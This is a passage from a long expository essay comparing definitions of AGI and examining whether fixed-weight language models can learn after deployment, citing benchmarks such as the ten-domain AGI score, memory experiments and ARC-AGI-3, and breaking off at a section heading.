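OpenAI has reportedly also used a very different, financial standard. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This test measures commercial success, which a narrow product can also achieve. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new principles OpenAI published in 2026 as less concerned with a future AGI and more with the present.

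### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) before proposing their own. They liked that OpenAI's definition ignores a system's inner workings, but doubted that its criterion, economic value, captures all of intelligence, including artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. They also objected that a system must be in use to create economic value, and law or ethics may keep a capable system out of use.

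Their own framework has two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare its English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
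|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
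| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues set a general system's level by its minimum performance over most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI must do at least as well as the median skilled person on most of these tasks, and could do far better on some. They think this level best matches many earlier ideas of AGI. Their levels don't require physical skills.

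"Levels of AGI" adopts the principle of judging "capabilities, not processes", but Level 0 of its framework, "No AI", is hard to reconcile with that principle. A calculator is placed at Level 0 even though it outperforms everyone at arithmetic and so, on performance alone, belongs at Level 5 with Stockfish. Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, can handle a very wide range of requests, but it is also at Level 0 because people do the work. At least in this extreme case, the rating depends on who solves the problem.

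Morris and colleagues give learning a larger place than OpenAI's charter does. They include "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help, and call these abilities prerequisites for generality. They consider learning essential because nobody can optimise a system in advance for every use. But they don't settle what share of the tasks a system must pass, or whether some tasks should be compulsory. If none are, a system could fail every test of learning and still pass overall.

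"Levels of AGI" doesn't specify how long the learning has to last. It rates the ChatGPT of 2023 as an Emerging AGI, so it can't require much lasting learning at that level. Its separate scale for autonomy runs from a tool that a person fully controls to an independent agent. That scale describes how people use a system, not how often its developers have to rework it.

The framework does not list tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which a group at Google published in 2026, adds a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should be able to match.

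### Ten cognitive domains

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had already proposed such a list in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. To make this measurable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on test results. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, then divides those into narrower ones that existing tests can measure. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd contrasts this list with the vague "wide range" of tasks in the earlier DeepMind framework.

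The ten domains each count for up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% signifies AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
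| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues still list scores for only these two models on the project's website. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, including Astra, so the 57% is out of date as a measure of the best systems.

Learning after deployment falls mainly under long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. In one sample task, the system has to format a balance sheet to a standard it discussed with the user earlier in the week. In others, it has to recall yesterday's conversation or the name of a person it met the day before. Both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "amnesia", because the model must learn the context again in every interaction. The reasoning domain gives one more point for "adaptation", which means working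 out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 didn't get that point either.

Because AGI requires a score of 100%, a system with no lasting memory can't qualify, which makes the definition stricter than "Levels of AGI" in this respect. But the memory tests are modest, and a system that can remember a grocery list for a week might still be unable to learn bookkeeping. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that breadth here means covering many domains, not carrying abilities over to new conditions. It also credits Hendrycks and colleagues with fixing the domains in advance, which stops anyone from choosing a flattering subset afterwards. But they don't say whether a system may rely on prompts. If it may, developers could supply part of the answer in a carefully written prompt.

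The total can hide a missing ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system is generally intelligent if it can't retain anything between sessions, however many points it earns for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) traces the problem to the averaging, which lets great strength in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. If an evaluator instead multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, a single zero would reduce the total to zero, and GPT-5 would score no better than GPT-4. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the weakness. They say a system that scores 90% with no long-term storage would still be severely limited, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

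Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a model's strength to cover for a weakness. For example, developers give a model with no lasting memory a very long input, perhaps an entire program's code, so that it can look up what it never learned. Although this can get the task done, they object to it for reasons that fit a capability definition. They say the method takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

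### Were language models already general in 2023?

In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued that models such as GPT-4 were already AGIs. As Morris and colleagues summarise the argument, generality is the key property of AGI, and these models had it because they could discuss many topics, perform many tasks, work in several languages, handle more than text, and "learn" from a few examples in their input.

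Agüera y Arcas and Norvig include learning in their definition, but the kind they accept may disappear when the conversation ends. If learning had to last, GPT-4 would have failed, since it scored zero for long-term storage.

In 2026 Agüera y Arcas told Musser that people confuse generality with level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Developers had trained those models only to predict the next word, but he thinks this task is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it acquires a much broader capacity, because predicting well requires considerable knowledge of the world. Musser points out that people are different, since some who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

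Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but also require performance. If a model attempts calculations of every kind but often gets them wrong, they give its generality little weight. They therefore place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at the Emerging level, Legg's older one at Competent and OpenAI's at Virtuoso. On this reading, people using these three definitions could agree about everything GPT-4 could do and still disagree about whether it was an AGI.

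### Typical people and the full range of cognition

Legg's older definition describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He now calls roughly this threshold "minimal AGI". It is minimal in that a system could reach it without matching the best human scientists. Morris and colleagues complain that the older wording doesn't specify which tasks or which people it means. It also doesn't specify how much learning to require. Most people can learn a new job within months, so learning a job seems to be a typical cognitive task, but an evaluator who tests only the skills a system already has would miss it.

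Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes him describing a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". According to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026), he means the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

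The test is attractive because the system couldn't have found the theory in its training data. But it doesn't quite meet Chollet's standard of developer-aware generalization, because the developers know the theory and could steer the system towards it through their choice of texts or mathematical exercises. The test also measures discovery, so a system could pass without learning anything lasting during use. Given enough time to reason, a model with fixed weights might derive the theory from what it already knew and have no memory of it the next day. If the full range of cognition includes learning, as it presumably does, Hassabis would need a second test for it.

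### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun of New York University, keep the requirement that a system adapt but drop the claim that it is general. They classify definitions by whether a system must be able to do tasks immediately or only learn to do them, and by which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or only important things humans can do.

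Their own proposal is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, and they leave others to define "useful".

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" because they think human intelligence is specialised. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and planning, and people don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but a program on an ordinary computer can play far better, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

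Hassabis and Elon Musk replied in late 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt even that. They add that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. Legg and Hutter disagreed with Wang over much the same point about limited resources.

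Their case against broad performance rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method works best for every problem. They infer that a system that spreads finite effort over an unlimited range of tasks will do worse than one that concentrates on a few. The theorem counts against a system being best at everything, but much less against one being good at most of what people do, because human tasks share much of their structure and practice at one can help with another. General-purpose models have also matched a specialised competition agent at the Mathematical Olympiad.

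Goldfeder and colleagues drop the term AGI but keep much of the idea. An intelligence that could adapt to outperform people at *any* human task would have a broader reach than most proposed AGIs, but it could start with little skill as long as it learned quickly.

A harder problem is that the metric leaves unclear who does the adapting. It refers to an agent acquiring skills, which suggests that the agent learns without its developers. But the paper's main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose developers designed its structure and training for that one task. The paper also recommends building the strongest available specialists and engineering the coordination between them. If developers build a new specialist for every task, the result is a general algorithm that relies on a skilled team. Learning speed doesn't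 settle the matter either, because AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours but needed thousands of chips and developers to set up the game. A useful measure would have to state whose time counts, and how much computing and data the learner may use.

### Xu's objection

Goldfeder and colleagues recommend combining specialists, but Xu considers any definition that would reward this flawed. He writes that under "Levels of AGI" the best way to build an AGI might be to design a specific solution for each problem and integrate the solutions on one computer. He thinks the framework overlooks how a system acquires its abilities, and so risks repeating the AI effect.

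MIRI had already imagined such a product, a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs and is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. MIRI denied that it would be generally intelligent, because it might be unable to solve arbitrary problems or transfer learning from one area to another. But MIRI admitted that individual people are also terrible or mediocre at most tasks, so an uneven set of skills is not enough to distinguish a Kludge AI from a person.

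Psychologists' idea of general intelligence doesn't expose the Kludge AI either. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) explains that psychologists use the term for the correlation between abilities rather than their number. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 language models on five tests. In a similar analysis of four tests, the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onward, though the later group contained only four models.

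By the psychologists' standard, then, the models show general intelligence. But Krakauer warns that the correlation doesn't prove that a single ability explains all the scores, because newer models tend to be better at everything and companies train them on overlapping data. MIRI predicted that with more hardware, many of the Kludge AI's separate programs would improve together, so their scores would also be correlated.

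Morris and colleagues have a better defence against the objection. They want a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding new tasks. A collection of ready-made solutions would fail many of the new tasks, as well as the tests of learning. Xu is too harsh when he says that the framework overlooks the process, because learning new skills is one of its tasks. His objection still applies to any version that has a fixed list of tasks, or that lets a system fail the learning tests and pass on its other results. It also applies to OpenAI's charter, under which a company could in principle assemble a separate program for each job.

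### Effects and inner processes

People who define AGI by capability can accept that a combined product would teach researchers little about the mind, but it would still change the economy if it did most jobs better than people. A translator could lose work to such a system even if it consisted of 500 programs. Morris and colleagues argue that a machine's capabilities matter more for judging its impact than whether it thinks, and are much easier to measure. Morris told Scientific American that there were "important scientific questions" about how models produce their answers, but that the group wanted a practical definition. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* also describes questions that definition leaves open, including which tasks to use.

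The argument from effects is strong for policy, but it gives little reason to make AGI the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues list other kinds of AI that could matter strategically before or after AGI, such as AI that could engineer a pandemic or attack power grids. Someone who cares only about effects might do better to define these dangers directly.

Consciousness and understanding are inner processes that are hard to verify. Morris and colleagues point out that scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine, but they concede that research on models' inner workings may make some process-based measures possible later. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) mentions this concession while examining definitions that begin from seemingly neutral aims, such as a common language for comparing models.

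Unlike some other processes, learning has visible results. An evaluator can give a system an unfamiliar job, record its mistakes, let it practise for a month and test it again. Half of Xu's definition of adaptation is that performance must tend to improve, which the evaluator can check without looking inside the system. But the evaluator does need to know whether the system's developers changed anything during the month.

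How a system acquired a skill also helps to predict the system's effects. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that exams for people, such as the bar exam, can't distinguish a model that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do other things that the exam doesn't cover, but the same mark is weaker evidence of this for a machine. So an employer who cares only about results still has a reason to ask how the system acquired the skill, at least when the work is likely to change.

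### Two imagined systems

The definitions differ clearly when applied to two invented systems. System A is an expert at nearly everything on the day it is deployed, but learns nothing lasting in use. System B starts with little skill, but can learn any human job as fast as a person. The table's verdicts on B apply to the day it is deployed.

| Definition | Learning after deployment | Is A an AGI? | Is B an AGI? |
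|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not mentioned | Yes, if it outperforms people at most work | No |
| Morris and colleagues | One kind of task | Yes, unless tests of learning are compulsory | Emerging at most |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | At least a tenth of the score | No, at most 90% | No, because it lacks knowledge and skills |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Need not last | Yes | Doubtful |
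| Legg's minimal AGI | Included if it counts as a typical human task | Doubtful | Not yet |
| Hassabis's full range | Presumably included | Probably not | Not yet |
| Goldfeder and colleagues' SAI, which they don't call AGI | The core of the definition | No | Only if it can go on to exceed people |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | The core of the definition | No | Yes, if it also learns as efficiently as a person |
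| Xu | Necessary | No, unless temporary changes count | Yes |
| General system without developer intervention | Needed for problems beyond its existing skills | Only for problems within its skills | Yes, if users can teach it |

B's position improves with time. Morris and colleagues expect that being able to learn new skills may help a system move faster from one level to the next. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, B could score 100% after something like a human upbringing and education, but A would stay at 90% or below however long it ran.

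B would take much longer to meet OpenAI's standard. If there are 500 kinds of job and each takes three years to learn, one copy of B would need 1,500 years to learn them all in turn. But OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems". Five hundred copies could each learn one job in three years, and the group might then qualify if each copy did its job better than the people who do it now. A single system could do all the jobs by then only if the copies could combine what they had learned.

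A system might not be able to combine A's reliable expertise with B's speed of learning. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that different mental abilities can be in tension. Young children learn fast and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. She thinks similar limitations apply to machines.

A shopkeeper choosing between A and B would probably take A, at least for the first few years. If A's developers released a new version every month with the latest laws and products, A might cope with most changes sooner than B. A would do worse with things that only the shop's staff know, such as which supplier is always late, because someone would have to explain them to A again every morning.

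## Does a model whose weights are fixed still adapt?

If System A could keep notes, the shop's staff would not have to repeat themselves every morning. Its weights would not change after release, but it could look up which supplier is always late. Whether that counts as adapting depends on where a system has to store what it learns, and for how long.

### Three places to store what a system learns

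A deployed system can store new information in the model's current input, in an external memory or in the model's weights.

The input is everything the model processes to produce its next piece of output, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Researchers call improvement from this information in-context learning. Suppose a clerk tells the email sorter that messages about "alfândega", the Portuguese word for customs, belong in the delivery folder. The sorter can file the next such message correctly because the clerk's sentence is still in its input. The learning lasts until the session ends, or until the harness drops or summarises older text to make room. Developers measure that room in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had room for about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

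An external memory is a file or database outside the model. The harness lets the model write to it and later copies relevant passages back into the input. ChatGPT has one. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT at first saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user's instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added "dreaming", which reviews past chats in the background and selects what to keep. Such a memory lasts until someone deletes it or the software overwrites it, and it can hold far more than any input, but the model can use only what the harness retrieves. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) shows that old and new experiences then compete for limited space in the input.

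A change in the weights can affect every later answer without the model looking anything up. The weights can also hold skills that are hard to write down, such as fluency in a language. But developers usually have to make and test every change, and mistakes are harder to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

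| Store | How long the learning lasts | How much it can hold | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current input | Until the session ends or the harness removes the text | Up to a few million tokens | Usually the user, who supplies information |
| External memory | Until someone or something deletes or overwrites it | Almost any amount, but the model can reread only a little at a time | Developers once, to build it; then the system itself |
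| Weights | Until further training changes them | A great deal, but new learning can damage old skills | Usually developers, for every update |

Spending longer on an answer doesn't count as learning in any of these ways. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, treat persistence as the key distinction. A system that tries several solutions and picks the best may answer one question better, but the system itself usually doesn't change.

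### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers have a technical reason to keep weights fixed, apart from avoiding the loss of certification. A network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so training it on a new task can suddenly ruin its performance on an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A hypothetical network with a single weight, *w*, shows how training on new data can undo earlier learning. Suppose its error on English messages is (*w* − 2)² and its error on Portuguese messages is (*w* − 5)². Training on English sets *w* to 2, where the English error is 0. If developers then train it only on Portuguese, *w* moves to 5 and the English error rises to 9. The training procedure doesn't detect the damage because its data no longer includes any English. Training on both languages together would set *w* to 3.5, with an error of 2.25 on each. A real network has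 billions of weights, so some setting may serve both languages well, but training on Portuguese alone may not find it.

Hou and colleagues describe several remedies. Developers can mix old examples into the new training data, penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, or reserve different parts of the network for different tasks. Another common method, low-rank adaptation, adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which is fine for small changes but a poor way to turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

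These remedies reduce forgetting but do not eliminate it. In one experiment that Hou and colleagues cite, repeated fine-tuning weakened models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones declined more. In another experiment, some of the apparent forgetting was recoverable because the models had kept the knowledge but no longer applied it properly to the task.

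People forget too, but usually more gradually. Transformer attributes this to the brain's hippocampus storing new memories quickly while the neocortex changes slowly.

### Learning a bank's rules from feedback

An external memory avoids catastrophic forgetting in the weights because it leaves them unchanged. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested how much a system can learn this way by giving two models 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. In each task, another language model plays a customer with a hidden goal. The agent has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 policy documents and make the right changes to the bank's database. A program then checks those changes. Leading models solve only about 25% of these tasks in a single attempt.

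The agent attempted every task four times, finishing each round of 97 before it began the next. Tablan and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **No memory.** The agent can search the policy documents but keeps nothing from earlier conversations.
- **Verdict.** After each conversation, the agent finds out only whether it succeeded, and writes a lesson in an external memory.
- **Correction.** After a failure, the agent also receives the correct sequence of actions before it writes its lesson.

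They then froze the memory that each model had built from corrections and let the other model read it. The table gives the average success rate over all four rounds.

| Condition | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Verdict | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Correction | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's memory | 28.9% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Without a memory, neither model improved from round to round. The weights never changed, so the improvement must have come from the memory.

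The transfer results support the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 5 benefited from a much weaker model's notes, and Mistral Large did better with Claude's notes than in its best round with its own. On tasks that the writer of the notes had solved but the reader had never solved unaided, the reader succeeded with the notes in about 31% of attempts in both directions, though there were only seven such tasks for Claude.

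The memory may have only stored answers, since the tasks repeated and each correction contained the solution. Tablan and colleagues argue that the simulated customer varied its behaviour, so the agent had to recognise when a rule applied, and that another model could use the rules. Their argument is reasonable, but their results contain little evidence of broader learning. By late in the first round, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet first-round success was about the same as with no memory. They suspect this is because each task depends on its own rule. They ran each condition only once, and all three work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

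No developer had to change the agent between rounds, and a bank's own staff could give similar corrections. But developers had built the learning procedure with some care. After each failure, for example, the harness compared the agent's actions with the correct ones and showed the agent where they differed.

### Gains and losses over many tasks

In most jobs, tasks are related but not identical. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains sequences of such tasks in six fields, including programming, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names, and it scores higher if it uses fewer queries. Halfway through, many of the names and formats change, so the agent has to discard some of what it learned.

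A strong model might do well on such tasks without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting every task afresh, and calculated its gain:

*g* = (*r*<sub>with</sub> − *r*<sub>without</sub>) / (*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>without</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>with</sub> and *r*<sub>without</sub> are its average rewards with and without experience, and *r*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible average. If a system earned 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, its gain would be 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%.

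The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its work in its input, achieved about that, with a gain of 25.4%. All twelve systems gained something, but specially designed memories rarely did better than the plain history. With GPT-5.4, the plain history gave a gain of 20.1%, and Mem0, a system that automatically extracts and retrieves memories, gave 20.2%. A notepad that the model maintained itself gave only 7.8%, and ACE, another memory system, gave 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run as the plain history. Agents often kept mistaken early conclusions even when feedback contradicted them. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test systems that update their weights, so their results don't show whether such systems would learn more.

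Memory can also hurt an agent's performance. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, in *AGENTCL*, compared ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences designed so that later tasks could reuse earlier solutions. They report that memory often brought limited gains on ordinary sequences and sometimes made performance worse. One reason is that a lesson from one kind of task can mislead an agent on another. In a test of code repair, *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports that average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when the agent retrieved only lessons from the same family of tasks.

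Keeping everything in the input causes its own problems. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave three models up to 40 programming tasks in one session and compared the results with separate sessions. With an input limit of 200,000 tokens and summaries of older work, two of the models did about as well as in separate sessions, while DeepSeek v4 Pro did worse. With a limit of a million tokens, which let the models keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, all three did worse than in separate sessions, by 4.3 to 15.1 percentage points.

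In another set of tasks, an agent wrote a script that fetched at most 130 of a user's contacts. It left the script on disk and reused it in later tasks, where the limit could cause errors. The agent had learned something lasting but partly wrong. Across the three models, attempts succeeded 77.2% of the time when they used scripts with such fixed limits, and 86.7% of the time when they used scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything.

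Froger and colleagues reduced such losses by training a model on long sessions. On a kind of programming task it had not trained on, the model scored 6.0 points lower in a long session than in separate ones, compared with 21.9 points lower for a version trained on isolated tasks. Systems with fixed weights can therefore learn from experience after deployment, but how well they learn depends partly on how developers trained them.

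### Do any leading models update their own weights?

No leading model released by December 2026 appears to update its own weights while in use. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on October 27, 2026, describes language models as "largely static" once deployed. That is a general statement about the field, and a company could be running an unannounced system that does update its weights, though it would have good commercial reasons to advertise a model that learned permanently from its work.

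Researchers have built such systems on a smaller scale. Transformer describes Google's Titans, which attaches a small memory network to a frozen main model. The memory network changes its weights whenever it encounters something surprising. In HOPE, a later Google model, some weights change quickly and others slowly, so that new information is less likely to destroy old skills. The largest version had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than leading models are thought to have. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less".

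In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Ge Liu (2026) let an open model with 27 billion weights examine its graded answers, work out why it was failing and rewrite some of its weights without running a training algorithm. Its accuracy on new problems rose by 6.6 points and never fell over eight consecutive sessions. In one family of models, only the largest could do this, while the smaller ones made no edit or damaged themselves. The self-editing model did work that developers would normally do, but it had graded answers and practice problems, which a shop's inbox doesn't supply.

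### Does the learning have to reach the weights?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their main argument, the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge of it is always approximate. As circumstances change, different errors in that approximation will matter, so the agent has to keep correcting it. Sutton considers the phrase "continual learning" redundant because "All learning is continual." He thinks large language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable".

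The big world hypothesis is a strong reason to expect that any fixed body of knowledge will eventually fail. But it does not show that the corrections have to be in the weights, because an external memory can change every day too. Sutton and Javed's conclusion would rule out models with fixed weights only if some of what the agent needs to learn couldn't be stored in notes, which is plausible for some skills. For example, a new clerk can learn from a note which supplier is always late, but can't become fluent in Portuguese just by reading notes.

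Other researchers expect existing methods to be enough. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, wrote that scaling up current systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". *When Memories Get Good* predicts that written memories and better use of long inputs will make a practical form of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It also suggests training models to write memories that improve their later work.

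The experiment with Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 gives this view some support, because the lessons survived a change of model. A company could release a new model every few months and give it the previous model's notes. The new model would get local facts from the notes, and its new weights would add skills that the notes could not supply. This might work well for customers, but developers would still have to intervene regularly, and a shop that needed a new skill between releases would have to wait for the next one.

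The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models would transform society even if they never gained continual learning. Sutton and Javed could accept this claim, since it is about the models' effects rather than whether they are intelligent.

### A person who forms no new memories

Transformer compares a deployed model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who has anterograde amnesia and tattoos clues on his body. People with this condition keep many of their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. Like Drexler's imagined expert, they often seem intelligent, which is a problem for Xu's learning axiom.

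The best-known patient, Henry Molaison, had much of the hippocampus removed from both sides of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he forgot new people and events within minutes, but he could hold a conversation and scored above average on intelligence tests. Few people would say he had stopped being intelligent.

Xu could reply that Molaison still learned. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over three days, although he didn't remember doing it before. His brain could still change in lasting ways, so he was not a perfect parallel to a model with fixed weights.

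Suppose a machine restores a woman's brain every night to its exact state on one Monday morning. During the day she can learn a card game, follow a detective story and find the flaw in a contract. By the next morning she has lost all of it, including any improvement in skills like mirror drawing. Most people would still call her intelligent, so intelligence doesn't seem to require learning that lasts overnight.

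The axiom still holds if learning within a day counts as adaptation. Xu defines adaptation without specifying how long an improvement has to last. The woman meets Xu's definition when she gets better at the card game. A language model also meets it if it files messages more accurately as corrected examples accumulate in its input. Its weights stay the same, but the text and intermediate results stored by the running system change.

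This defence conflicts with Xu's remark that machine-learning systems exhibit no intelligence in testing. If learning within a session counts, the remark is false of a language model that improves during the test, although it still holds for AlphaZero's finished chess network. Xu could avoid the conflict by requiring learning to last beyond the session, but then he would have to deny that the woman is intelligent.

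Xu, however, defines *general* intelligence as adaptation to an open environment. If the woman's employer moves to another street, she will go to the old address every morning until someone tells her. One such change is easy to explain, but the changes accumulate. If each day brought one new fact that took a minute to read, a complete briefing after ten years would take about 61 hours. She would need a well-organised notebook and a way to find the right page. Hu and colleagues found the same retrieval problem in AI memories. She would also never become good at anything that takes more than a day to learn.

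Amnesia is a good objection to the claim that all intelligence requires lasting learning. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that general intelligence does, because a person with amnesia can be intelligent and still depend on others to keep up with the world.

### Which readings does a model with fixed weights meet?

The answer depends on how long learning has to last and on whether an external memory belongs to the system.

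| Reading | Fixed weights, current input only | Fixed weights and an external memory |
|---|---|---|
| Performance can improve within a session | Yes | Yes |
| Learning lasts between sessions | No | Yes, if the memory is part of the system |
| Learning accumulates without harming earlier skills | No | Partly |
| The model changes its own weights | No | No |
| The system takes on new problems without developer intervention | If its existing skills and the user's explanations are enough | Also if stored lessons supply what is missing |

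An external memory can reasonably be counted as part of the system. Like the harness, it belongs to the product that people use, and the definition based on developer intervention concerns the whole system. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) similarly denies that a frozen model with a temporary input is itself a continual learner, but accepts that such a model can be a component of one.

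With a memory, the email sorter could learn from the shop's staff which customers want a reply by phone. If it misfiled Portuguese messages because its training had included hardly any Portuguese, saving corrected examples might help it sort common complaints, but its developers would probably have to retrain it to handle the rest.

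## What do tests show when developers' help is withheld?

To learn what a system can do without its developers, testers need problems that the developers couldn't prepare it for, and they have to stop anyone from adjusting the system once a problem appears. The ARC Prize Foundation tried to do both with ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games that it released in March 2026. The best models scored below 1% at release, and several had passed 97% by November. But the scores depend heavily on the software around the model, and researchers disagree about whether that software is part of the system or help from its developers.

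### Games without instructions

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of a few keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the test, nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. A model gets only a short prompt stating that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

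Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, describe one of the games, code-named FT09. Small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and later levels add controls that change several tiles at once. A player has to discover all of this by clicking and watching what happens.

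The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the world would help as little as possible. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its annual competition.

To make sure people could solve the games, the foundation paid members of the public to try them at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 people took part and that every game had at least two players who beat it on their first attempt. The foundation therefore describes the test as 100% solvable by humans, although a typical person wouldn't solve all of it. All ten people who tried the public game R11L finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried BP35 did.

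### How the scoring works

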